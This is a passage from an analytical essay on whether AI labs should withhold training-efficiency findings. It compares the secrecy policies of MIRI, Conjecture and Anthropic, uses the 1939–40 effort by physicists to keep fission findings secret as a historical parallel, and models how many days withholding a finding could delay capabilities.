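Some of the MIRI work closest to deep learning was therefore public, while the secret programme was looking for an alternative to deep learning. This fits the probability-theory argument, which is about the risk of publishing new foundations. A comparison of known proposals carries little of that risk. MIRI is a limited precedent for withholding training-efficiency findings, because it mostly withheld other kinds of research.

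### What MIRI does now

In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of its own research, previously its main focus, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough. It still planned to continue some technical work. In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI described two teams, one to alert the world to the danger and one to help policymakers respond. The governance team's job was to work out how governments could halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks (MIRI, 2025).

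The governance team has since extended the idea of withholding well beyond the 2018 policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit research likely to advance the most capable AI. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

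Rising training efficiency is one of Scher and colleagues' main reasons for wanting to restrict research as well as chips. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² after a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be enough. They also worry about sudden jumps such as the Transformer, which one estimate credits with a 7.2-fold reduction, about two years' progress at the usual rate. They call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that limiting compute alone would still let capabilities advance through research.

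A treaty restricting frontier AI research would need inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including a review of certain research before publication. Another is to have an AI system screen all the code at high-risk organisations and report only what matters for compliance. For example, it could report that a file contains a novel training algorithm without showing inspectors the algorithm. This is close to an infohazard review, except that the reviewer works for an outside body and the researcher can't opt out.

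Scher acknowledges that this would be hard. He cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips provide. The draft treaty would allow up to 16 of those chips outside monitored facilities. Tracking chips would therefore miss much efficiency research, and inspectors would have to rely more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. He guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mostly because people and investors would avoid illegal work, but he calls the figure speculative.

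A policy like MIRI's 2018 one binds a single organisation, so a finding stays unknown only until someone else makes it. The proposed treaty is meant to lengthen that delay by stopping everyone at once. No government backs it, and its drafters say the political will does not yet exist.

### Conjecture's machinery

Conjecture wrote its policy for a company that runs experiments on neural networks and may find a way to train them faster. The policy covers only information that could directly speed up progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). It doesn't cover information that is merely embarrassing, for example.

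It lists five things that employees should presume to be infohazards:

- code that trains networks faster
- a new technique that does so
- a new and specific theory that leads to such techniques
- the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique for faster training
- the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one

The last two are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense, since the techniques themselves are already public.

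Conjecture's policy assigns every project one of three levels of secrecy. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. A private project may be shared with a group, which may be loosely defined, such as everyone at Conjecture or part of the alignment community. Anyone may know about a public project, and a post on an internet forum counts as public. Conjecture advised its staff to use the private level sparingly because it is clearer to make things either public or secret.

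Where possible, the policy applies these levels to projects and code repositories. Ideas are hard to track, so the policy aims to keep them within projects that have defined boundaries and members. Each secret or private project has an access document that records who knows about it and which facts they may discuss more freely (the whitelist). The document is itself a small security risk, as the policy notes.

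An infohazard coordinator has access to every secret and private project. At Conjecture this was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. His role was to settle doubtful cases and to know what the company as a whole was working on. Hardly anyone else could know this, because employees were supposed to tell each other only that they were on a secret project.

| Decision | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Start a project as secret | Anyone can ask, and the coordinator accepts unless he can show that the matter is too complicated to accept at once |
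| Tell one more person a secret | The members; the coordinator settles any objection and can also veto a unanimous yes |
| Move from secret to private | Every member and the coordinator |
| Move from private to public | Every member, plus a strong majority of trusted people outside |
| Move from public or private to secret | The coordinator and, in most cases, the project lead, after the person proposing it has made the case |

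Projects are easier to make secret than to release, because one employee can have one made secret more or less by asking, and one member can then block its release.

### A faster schedule goes through the policy

Suppose a researcher at Conjecture is studying how a small model's behaviour changes late in training, as part of a public project. She tries an unusual learning-rate schedule to lengthen the period she is studying, and notices that the model reaches its normal loss with two-thirds of the compute, so m = 1.5.

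Techniques that train networks faster are on the list, so she goes to the coordinator. He and the project lead discuss what the finding covers, where she has written it down, who knows and who ought to know, and what secrecy level it should have. They move the schedule into a new secret project and keep the study of late training public. She moves her code and notes into a folder that only people listed in the access document can open. From then on she discusses the schedule in person when she can, because the policy discourages putting secrets in writing.

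Under Conjecture's policy, a researcher on a secret project can tell a colleague who asks about her work that the project is secret. If an outsider asks directly whether Conjecture is hiding something, she shouldn't lie. She should practice "meta-honesty" by saying openly that a policy stops her from discussing some things, and why.

Next she wants a mathematician to check whether the gain should hold in larger models. She proposes him to the project lead, who tells the other members and gives them a chance to object. If nobody objects and the coordinator doesn't veto it, the mathematician goes on the list. To share the result with a whole group of alignment researchers elsewhere, she would have to move the project to "private", and every member and the coordinator would have to agree.

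Four months later, a university group publishes the same schedule. The policy has no clause that releases a finding once others have it, so the project still has to go from secret to private and then from private to public, with the members voting at each step and outsiders consulted at the second. Even if she never mentions her own discovery and says only that Conjecture trains with the university's schedule, she is disclosing the fourth item on the list. Keeping this restriction is defensible if few people have noticed the paper, but researchers may stay bound to secrecy after the rediscovery lag has ended and most of the benefit of secrecy is gone.

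Conjecture's policy prescribes immediate dismissal for intentional leaks, including by senior leaders. Deliberately telling a friend at a large AI company would count, for example. The policy also asks employees to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeat its terms. The coordinator decides whether a leak was intentional and has to be open about his verdict with the others who knew the secret. If he is the suspect, the next person in the line of succession decides, possibly with outside help. Honest mistakes are treated much more gently, because Conjecture wanted people to report them quickly.

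### A process with few criteria

After Conjecture published the policy, one critic objected that it was more of a process document than a policy. It specified whom to ask and what to write down but, apart from the list of five, didn't help people decide whether a particular idea was an infohazard and why. The critic wondered whether the real criteria were written down somewhere but kept secret.

The objection is fair for training efficiency. Techniques with m = 1.02 and m = 10 both train networks faster, so the policy treats both as presumed infohazards and handles them the same way. It sets no minimum gain, and its criteria don't include whether the gain holds at large scale or how soon others are likely to find the same thing. By default, any new project that could *conceivably* lead to capabilities progress should start as secret. Separate guidance for employees was more relaxed. It allowed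 them to discuss an idea freely if it would help alignment and had a low probability of boosting capabilities, but they had to judge that probability themselves.

Crude rules have some advantages, though. Estimating m at the scale of a frontier model may take more compute than a small company has, and a researcher who has just found something exciting is badly placed to judge how dangerous it is. A rule that researchers must tell the coordinator about anything that trains networks faster is easy to remember. The drawback is that it creates many worthless secrets alongside the few that matter, each with its own list of members and restrictions on what they may say.

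Other readers saw practical problems. A coordinator with power over every project can easily become a bottleneck. If he takes weeks to approve each new member, the team will work without people who could have helped, so one reader wanted coordinators to be required to answer quickly. Another noticed that the unanimity rule gets harder to satisfy as more people learn a secret. If each member has an independent 90% chance of agreeing to release it, a group of five will agree 59% of the time and a group of fifteen only 21%. Conjecture had the opposite worry about large groups, that each extra member makes a leak more likely.

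Conjecture also acknowledged in its guidance that secrecy takes an emotional toll. Many of its employees were young immigrants who socialized mostly with coworkers, and much of that socializing involved talking about projects. The company expected stressed or isolated people to be more likely to leak, and considered giving a team a confidant who knew only the outline of its project.

This looks like the reverse of what MIRI reported, but the two arrangements differ. MIRI wanted researchers to be able to talk freely with colleagues, without first having to judge each idea. Conjecture restricted what colleagues in the same company could share with each other, so a researcher on a two-person secret project could talk freely about it with only one other person. The effect of closed settings on creativity probably depends on how many people are included, and secrets are harder to keep in larger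 groups.

Conjecture's website still carried the policy in September 2025, under its original date. The policy requires quarterly reviews at which staff could propose changes, so the posted version is weak evidence of what the company does now. Conjecture may still follow it, but may also have changed the rules or largely stopped applying them.

### Anthropic's categories and its review

Anthropic sorted its research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at any sort of task and includes work on efficiency gains. Anthropic generally doesn't publish it. Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science is the study of whether models really are aligned, and includes mechanistic interpretability and data attribution.

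This classification depends on what a finding does. If an interpretability team at Anthropic came across the schedule with m = 1.5, the schedule would count as capabilities research even though the team wasn't doing any. The paper the team had meant to write, about what models learn late in training, is a harder case. It belongs to alignment science, but a careful reader might work out the schedule from it.

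A reader raised almost exactly this problem when the statement appeared. He noted that Hyena's designers had just credited interpretability work, and suggested that perhaps more of it should stay private. He also asked about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further using people's ratings of its answers. Anthropic regarded this as safety research, but it had made models much more useful and was presumably part of what made Claude worth holding back in 2022.

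An Anthropic employee replied that the company did not consider any whole research area safe to publish. It weighed each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and had a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. The employee declined to discuss in detail what Anthropic regarded as safe to publish, saying that doing so would not be responsible.

The three categories are only a starting point, and the decision rests on weighing harms against benefits, which Conjecture's policy doesn't require. In principle this is a better test. It would let Anthropic publish a trivial efficiency gain that came with an important safety result, and hold back an interpretability paper that revealed a large one. But outsiders can't tell how well the test works, because Anthropic hasn't described its review procedure. Conjecture did publish its procedure, though with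 few criteria. To judge Anthropic's review, outsiders would need to know who the reviewers are, whether they can estimate m for a result they have not scaled up, and how often they decide against publication.

The employee's reluctance is understandable, because competitors could use a precise list of what a company considers too dangerous to publish to work out where to look. That reluctance also makes the review hard to distinguish from ordinary trade secrecy.

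The 2023 statement was still on Anthropic's website, unchanged, in July 2026. In February 2026, the company rewrote its framework for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The rewritten policy commits Anthropic to publishing Risk Reports about its models, though it may redact sensitive details, such as training methods. Anthropic also aims to have credible, independent outsiders review the reports.

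Documented rules are harder to find elsewhere. In one online discussion, safety researchers trying to list such policies named MIRI, Anthropic and Conjecture. Beyond those, they had mostly impressions and hearsay. One thought that OpenAI held back some capabilities work but knew of no written policy, and had heard that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, was once developing a policy.

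## Can a finding be shared with trusted groups only?

Selective sharing falls between secrecy and publication. It suits training-efficiency findings because they need outside checks. The researcher with the m = 1.5 schedule could ask a few colleagues elsewhere to test it on larger models, where Muon's advantage shrank. If those colleagues keep the schedule to themselves, the rest of the field won't learn about it.

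### Differential publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that researchers show risky work to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely, an approach they call differential publishing. They offer no general rule for deciding which work is risky. The decision depends on how easily a result advances alignment compared with how much it could advance capabilities.

Trusted readers can help the author decide whether to publish more widely. They may know that the finding is already in an old paper, or that the efficiency gain disappears at a billion parameters. In either case, the author can publish.

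Publishing in a small venue is a less reliable way to limit an audience. Hobbhahn and Chan noted that a post on an alignment forum usually has few readers, many of whom care about safety, but some posts go viral. Neel Nanda's work on grokking (a network's sudden shift from memorising its examples to generalising from them) also circulated among academic interpretability researchers after a Twitter thread about it spread widely.

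They also warned against inferring too much from a good track record, because a few publishing decisions probably account for most of the impact. A researcher who has released five minor results without harm still knows very little about what releasing a major one would do.

### Soares's closed network

Nate Soares of MIRI wanted a more lasting arrangement. In his 2023 forum post *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he endorsed a network across organisations whose members would share freely with each other and commit not to use what they learned to push the capabilities frontier. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that he would want the network to be a large and thriving community, closed to the rest of the world, that kept its promise until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely.

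Under differential publishing, an author chooses who can read each result. In Soares's network, members would promise confidentiality once and then see everything. This avoids a lot of negotiation, but one unreliable member could expose far more than under differential publishing.

Soares did not think all interpretability research had to be private yet. He guessed that the field was not near any insight that would improve capabilities much, and that making it private would stunt its growth. But if the field succeeded enough to matter, he expected researchers to stumble on serious capability improvements before they made AI safe, and he thought the work would need to be private by then. He considered privacy much more important for direct capabilities research. A faster training method is immediately useful to developers, so by his reasoning it should stay inside the network as soon as someone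 finds it.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Conjecture argued for keeping such groups small because each added person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. That drops to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. For n people who each keep quiet with probability p, the chance is pⁿ, which is much higher for smaller groups.

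| People who know | p = 99% | p = 95% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 15 | 86% | 46% | 21% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 4% |

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that leaks are independent, meaning that one person's leak does not change the chance of anyone else's. But leaks often have a common cause. Suppose all 30 people keep their notes in one shared folder, an intruder has a 4% chance of getting into it, and each person separately has a 1% chance of talking. Each person's notes and conversation then stay private with a probability of about 95%, as before. But the finding stays secret with a probability of 0.96 × 0.74, or 71%, instead of 21%, because when leaks tend to happen together, there are more cases in which none happens.

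People also differ in how discreet they are, which makes a leak more likely. If 27 members each have a 99% chance of keeping quiet and three each have only a 60% chance, the average is about 95%, but the chance that nobody talks is 16%. Without those three, it would be 76%. Choosing members carefully can therefore matter more than strictly limiting their number, although a group seldom knows in advance which members are least discreet.

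Conjecture also gives no time period for its probabilities. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping a secret for one year, and the risk is the same every year, the chance that 30 people all keep it for three years is about 40%. A group that wants only a six-month head start can include more members than one that wants permanent secrecy.

A written access list keeps the group from growing unnoticed and gives members a place to start looking for the source of a leak, which may make them more careful, although it does not stop anyone from talking. Conjecture keeps people on record after they leave a project because they still know the secret. For the same reason, the number of people who know a secret almost never falls, even when staff change employers.

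Splitting people into small groups limits the damage from a leak. If 30 people each have a 95% chance of keeping a secret, and they work on six secrets in separate groups of five, the chance that nobody leaks is still 21%. But each secret has a 77% chance of not leaking, and one careless person can expose only one of the six.

### Who would belong, and what would bind them?

When Hobbhahn and Chan asked researchers for their opinions, Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that organisations had little infrastructure for communicating with any security or trust. Conjecture's policy covered a little of this. If two organisations collaborated on a secret project, each one's infohazard coordinator would have access, and they would agree on somebody to settle disputes. A commenter on Soares's post wanted much more, including central lists of trustworthy people and organisations, standard security levels,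 and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The commenter accepted that this would make research less efficient, and hoped some organisation would take on developing and testing such measures. Outsiders may have trouble telling whether such a network exists, since one that works well would leave few public traces.

Sharing findings only with trusted groups would probably exclude independent researchers. One participant in the debate over publishing interpretability research favoured keeping results within a "local cluster". When asked how that would work beyond a single organisation, they admitted that they mostly meant a single research group and had no better answer for independent researchers or small organisations. They also suggested a preprint site where authors would choose their readers and readers would legally agree not to use the work for capabilities without permission, but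 they could not picture it working. Invitation-only workshops would be easier to arrange but would still favour people the organisers already know.

It is harder to decide whether to admit employees of frontier developers. In the same debate, one side expected Anthropic's interpretability researchers to feel pressure to help the company's capabilities work, if only because their colleagues would find such results exciting. The other side thought the team had almost complete freedom to choose its research. Even someone who sincerely promises not to use a finding that a certain schedule works may propose experiments in that direction without noticing why. Stephen Casper wanted risky work to go to people with no stake in any resulting windfall, which would exclude employees who own shares in their company. But excluding all frontier developers' staff would leave out the people best able to test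 whether a gain holds at large scale.

Bushnaq suggested starting with honour-based nondisclosure agreements, which have no legal force, so that researchers would already have the habit of secrecy when they urgently needed it. Conjecture also relied mainly on reputation. It thought the alignment field was small enough that the threat of permanent damage to a person's reputation would deter leaks.

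But reputation deters leaks only if people can trace them. If a member passes on an efficiency finding and a company uses it in a private training run, people outside the company may never know. A signed contract has much the same weakness, because the company can often plausibly claim that its own engineers found the method.

Members would also need to agree on what they were promising. Researchers disagree about which ideas are dangerous, and if each repeated whatever seemed harmless to them, little would stay secret. Under one rule proposed on an alignment forum, the person who shares an idea decides whether it is dangerous, and the listener keeps quiet even if the worry seems silly. The promise doesn't apply if the listener already knew the idea, and it ends if they later find it independently. In a more flexible version, someone who would have discovered the idea a week later has to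 keep quiet for only a week. This would limit secrecy to roughly the rediscovery lag, which Conjecture's policy does not do. However, the listener has to judge honestly when they would have found the idea, which is very hard once they have heard it.

The forum post *My Mental Model of Infohazards* rejects sharing secrets with trusted groups at all. It argues that the only stable numbers of people who can know a secret are zero, one and everyone. On this view, a secret shared by several people makes nobody safer and only gives those people a head start over everyone else, so they should make it public after a responsible disclosure process with their government.

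The author concedes that others may care more about the difference between a secret that lasts forever and one that lasts a long time. The case for delay rests entirely on that difference. If others will find the schedule within a year, the group only has to keep it secret for a year. The complaint about power is harder to answer, because a developer inside the group could train the same model for two-thirds of the cost while its competitors paid full price. Soares's network would depend on members keeping what they learned secret and keeping their promise not to use it.

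### The physicists' secret

The best-documented attempt to share findings only with trusted groups concerned nuclear fission. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed it in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) from the participants' papers and interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried since the early 1930s that a chain reaction might release enormous energy from atomic nuclei. In 1935 he proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and disliked secrecy in science.

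In January 1939, news reached New York that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If the split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons might split more nuclei, and a bomb might be possible. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this secret, but Fermi dismissed the idea.

On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. He warned of the danger and said a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on restrictions. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed the idea had been dropped. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

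Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing. Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay their papers under pressure from Szilard and Edward Teller, but he now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, the number that would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

At the end of March, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts. Prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr, though doubtful, went along.

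Joliot refused to join the secrecy agreement. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, says he apparently refused because of a single letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had joined. Weart found several reasons. Joliot believed in open international science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, he might lose the funding he needed to develop nuclear power. He and his colleagues also thought that manuscripts circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An inaccurate American press report, suggesting that the Washington group had already announced the French discovery, made secrecy look even more pointless.

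In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, which began to support research on nuclear energy.

### The committee of 1940

After war began in September 1939, French, British and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists mostly kept publishing. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a few others to hold back papers. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications before they had established their reputations.

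In the spring of 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded the National Research Council to set up a censorship committee. Journal editors sent it papers they were unsure about publishing, and Breit circulated those on fission to a small subcommittee, which advised the editors whether to print them. A limited number of researchers could still read the withheld papers. Breit promised to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. According to the Smyth Report, the arrangement was entirely voluntary and very successful, and was still nominally in force in June 1945. By then it had little to review because most of the physicists had joined war research.

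At least one important paper was still published. In June 1940, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reported an essential step towards making plutonium, unaware of the connection with fission. Louis Turner at Princeton had seen that connection, and Szilard had just persuaded him to withhold a paper predicting that the resulting element could fuel a chain reaction.

The lack of American publications on fission may also have helped convince the Soviets that the United States was working on a bomb, according to the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books, which draws on a book by the physicist Herbert York. This is weak evidence, but it fits Bostrom's warning that a visible attempt to suppress an idea can draw attention to it.

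### Did the graphite secret matter?

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap, while the alternative, heavy water, was scarce. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured a very low neutron absorption for carbon. Szilard wanted to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked Fermi to withhold it.

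German scientists later measured a much higher absorption and chose heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought publishing the American number could have made the Germans reconsider graphite, and so might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give a different explanation, after recalculating the wartime measurements with modern data. Pure carbon has a neutron absorption of about 3.2 millibarns. The German sample, which the physicist Walther Bothe tested in January 1941, came to 7.7, while the purest American graphite came to 4.1. A German calculation had put the highest value at which neutrons could still multiply at 7.8, so Bothe's graphite was barely usable. It contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, than any graphite Fermi considered. The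 Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had no comparable source, and its steel industry was short of coke.

Keeping Fermi's number secret probably made little difference. The Germans could have learned from the number that impurities caused Bothe's result, but another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron a few months later without it. By February 1942 the German army knew of the impurities and still rejected graphite, because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce.

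Historians took a long time to reach this view. Cameron Reed's *Piles of piles* (2020) still refers to Bothe's "error" and says his experiment had profound consequences for the German programme. Six years later, *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), which Reed co-wrote, calls the measurement correct and heavy water the right choice. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. Its scientists learned from McMillan and Abelson's paper that reactors would produce the element now called plutonium, but made little use of the knowledge.

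A memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in Britain in March 1940 is a better candidate for a secret that mattered. It explained how a bomb could work with nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons. They apparently wrote it in only a few days, yet German physicists never produced an equivalent. Popp and colleagues think the German physicists were capable of doing so. Nobody in their government had asked them for the analysis, so it is hard to attribute its absence to secrecy alone.

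### How far the comparison holds for machine learning

Szilard's 1939 plan failed before any member could leak. He was willing to trust Joliot with the manuscripts, but Joliot refused to join, and his group could do the experiments itself. Conjecture's arithmetic leaves out this risk. Even if thirty people all keep a training method secret, a laboratory outside the agreement may discover it independently.

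Joliot feared losing credit and funding to rivals who published first, and an academic machine-learning group might fear the same today. A network could easily copy the physicists' remedies by recording the date of each withheld finding, guaranteeing its author credit on release, and compensating junior members for papers they could not publish. A safety researcher could also make a mistake like McMillan and Abelson's by publishing an explanation of training without noticing the faster method it suggests.

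Secrecy was much easier to organise in 1940, however. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal editor's office, so Breit could reach most authors with a few letters. Machine-learning researchers can post a paper, a forum comment or working code without asking an editor. In early 1939, very few laboratories could detect fission neutrons, and only the groups in Paris and New York were doing such experiments. By contrast, 36 people set records in the NanoGPT speedrun, using eight graphics chips per run.

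The war also made physicists more willing to accept secrecy. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the committee six months earlier. By the summer of 1940 German troops were overrunning France, and American physicists largely agreed on whom they were keeping secrets from. A safety network, by contrast, would have to keep its findings from companies that employ some of its members, and from other companies whose work many researchers admire.

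The number Fermi withheld in 1940 was useless without hundreds of tons of very pure graphite. A developer already has everything needed to use a learning-rate schedule, so a single leak could undo the secrecy much faster than it would have then.

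## How much time can withholding one finding buy?

Even if nobody leaks a withheld finding, other developers can eventually make the same progress without it by buying more chips and improving their methods. The delay therefore depends on both the size of the efficiency gain and how fast those developers are progressing. The model below combines the two to give a rough sense of whether the delay is days, months or years. It is an illustration and makes simplifications, such as assuming instant adoption.

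### A simple model

Suppose that developers' effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and that someone finds a way to multiply effective compute by m. Other developers get this efficiency gain immediately if the discoverer publishes the finding, but only after the rediscovery lag, L, if the discoverer withholds it.

Now take a capability that requires some fixed amount of effective compute. Let t be the time until developers reach it if the discoverer publishes today. Without the finding, they are still short by a factor of m at time t, and ordinary growth has to make up the difference. In d years, growth multiplies effective compute by g^d, so they catch up when g^d = m, or

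d = ln m / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the longest delay that withholding can cause. The wait is shorter if someone rediscovers the finding in the meantime. Developers then get the missing factor of m at time L and reach the capability at once, after a delay of only L − t. And if t is later than L, everyone has the finding before it makes a difference to that capability, so there is no delay at all. Putting these cases together gives

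delay = max(0, min(ln m / ln g, L − t))

If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, g is 15. Withholding a finding with m = 1.1 then buys at most 13 days, and withholding one with m = 2 buys at most 93. A developer with a fixed budget gains only from better methods, so g is 3 and the maximums rise to 32 and 230 days. The two estimates of Muon's advantage over AdamW, 2 and 1.1, therefore give maximum delays that differ by 80 days for a frontier developer.

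Rediscovery can cut these figures sharply. In the example with m = 1.5, a university group publishes the schedule four months after Conjecture's researcher found it. With g = 15, secrecy could delay a model by up to 55 days. A model that publication would have made possible after one month arrives the full 55 days late. One that would have been possible after 100 days arrives 22 days late, and one possible after six months arrives on time.

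People who withhold findings often worry about systems that are still years away. In this model, keeping a learning-rate schedule secret delays a dangerous system that is five years away only if the secret lasts more than five years.

### How fast is effective compute growing?

The hardware half of g is fairly well known. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, estimates in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. For a broader set of notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, its *Training compute of frontier AI models* found 4.1-fold growth a year.

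This pace may not last. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The leading companies have outpaced that by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which Epoch AI points out they can't do indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If frontier training compute slowed to 2.5-fold growth while methods kept improving threefold, withholding a finding with m = 2 would gain up to 126 days instead of 93.

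The rate at which methods improve is much less certain. The threefold figure comes from the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covered only pre-training and only models up to 2023. Most newer estimates are higher.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. Ho and colleagues then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

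C = k · ln F + b

where k is how strongly capability responds to compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared smaller and larger models trained with the same recipe, which they could do for only three families of Meta's Llama models. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by k converts this into compute: e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

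The range around that number is 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. Llama 3.1 alone implies a 20-fold yearly reduction, while the two older families imply fourfold and fivefold reductions. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got a ninefold reduction, with a range of 3 to 40.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from its Technical Governance Team, reports much faster progress, but it measures something different: how quickly other models can reach a capability with less compute once one model has reached it. For each of a dozen capability levels, MIRI took the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for training compute and fitted a line through them. Compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Individual lines ranged from twofold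 to 30,000-fold, which is a reason to doubt the method. MIRI's overall judgement was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba makes a high figure more believable. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. In a comment on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, and that newer models do more computation while answering, which training compute doesn't include. But the critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress. When asked to forecast how much the training compute needed for a given capability would fall over the next year, the critic expected about 13-fold, compared with MIRI's 20-fold.

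Part of the gap between MIRI's figure and the others comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation saves compute for a follower but is less useful to a developer whose own model is already the most capable. MIRI's rate therefore fits a compute-poor actor with a fixed budget better than it fits a frontier developer. At 20-fold a year, a finding with m = 2 would delay such an actor by at most 84 days, rather than 230. However, Gundlach and colleagues found much slower progress at small scale, about 1.5-fold a year, though they did not count better data.

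Ho later reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The estimates, including their error bars, ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess was tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, including improvements made after pre-training. He suspected that much of the measured progress came from better data. He also noted that the 2024 method, which he had helped to develop, treats all developers as having equally good software at any one time. This is clearly false and could have biased the result badly in either direction.

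Some recent work still supports a figure near three. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models and separated improvements shared across the field from advantages particular to one developer. The shared improvements, which are the part of progress that publication can most directly affect, cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also uses a threefold rate for methods, multiplies it by 1.5 for better hardware and 2.5 for higher spending, and rounds the result down to a g of 10.

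The table shows the longest delay, in days, under several of these assumptions.

| Yearly growth | g | m = 1.1 | m = 1.5 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5×, methods 3× (older baseline) | 15 | 13 | 55 | 93 |
| Compute 5×, methods 6× (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 30 | 10 | 44 | 74 |
| Compute 5×, methods 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 50 | 9 | 38 | 65 |
| Fixed budget, methods 1.5× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5 | 86 | 365 | 624 |
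| Fixed budget, methods 3× (older baseline) | 3 | 32 | 135 | 230 |
| Fixed budget, methods 20× (MIRI) | 20 | 12 | 49 | 84 |

The dispute over how fast methods improve has a limited effect on the delay for frontier developers, because the delay depends on the logarithm of g. If methods improve 60-fold a year instead of threefold, the longest delay from withholding a twofold finding falls only from 93 days to 44. The uncertainty matters much more for actors with fixed budgets, because they have no hardware growth to reduce its effect.

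### When one finding leads to others

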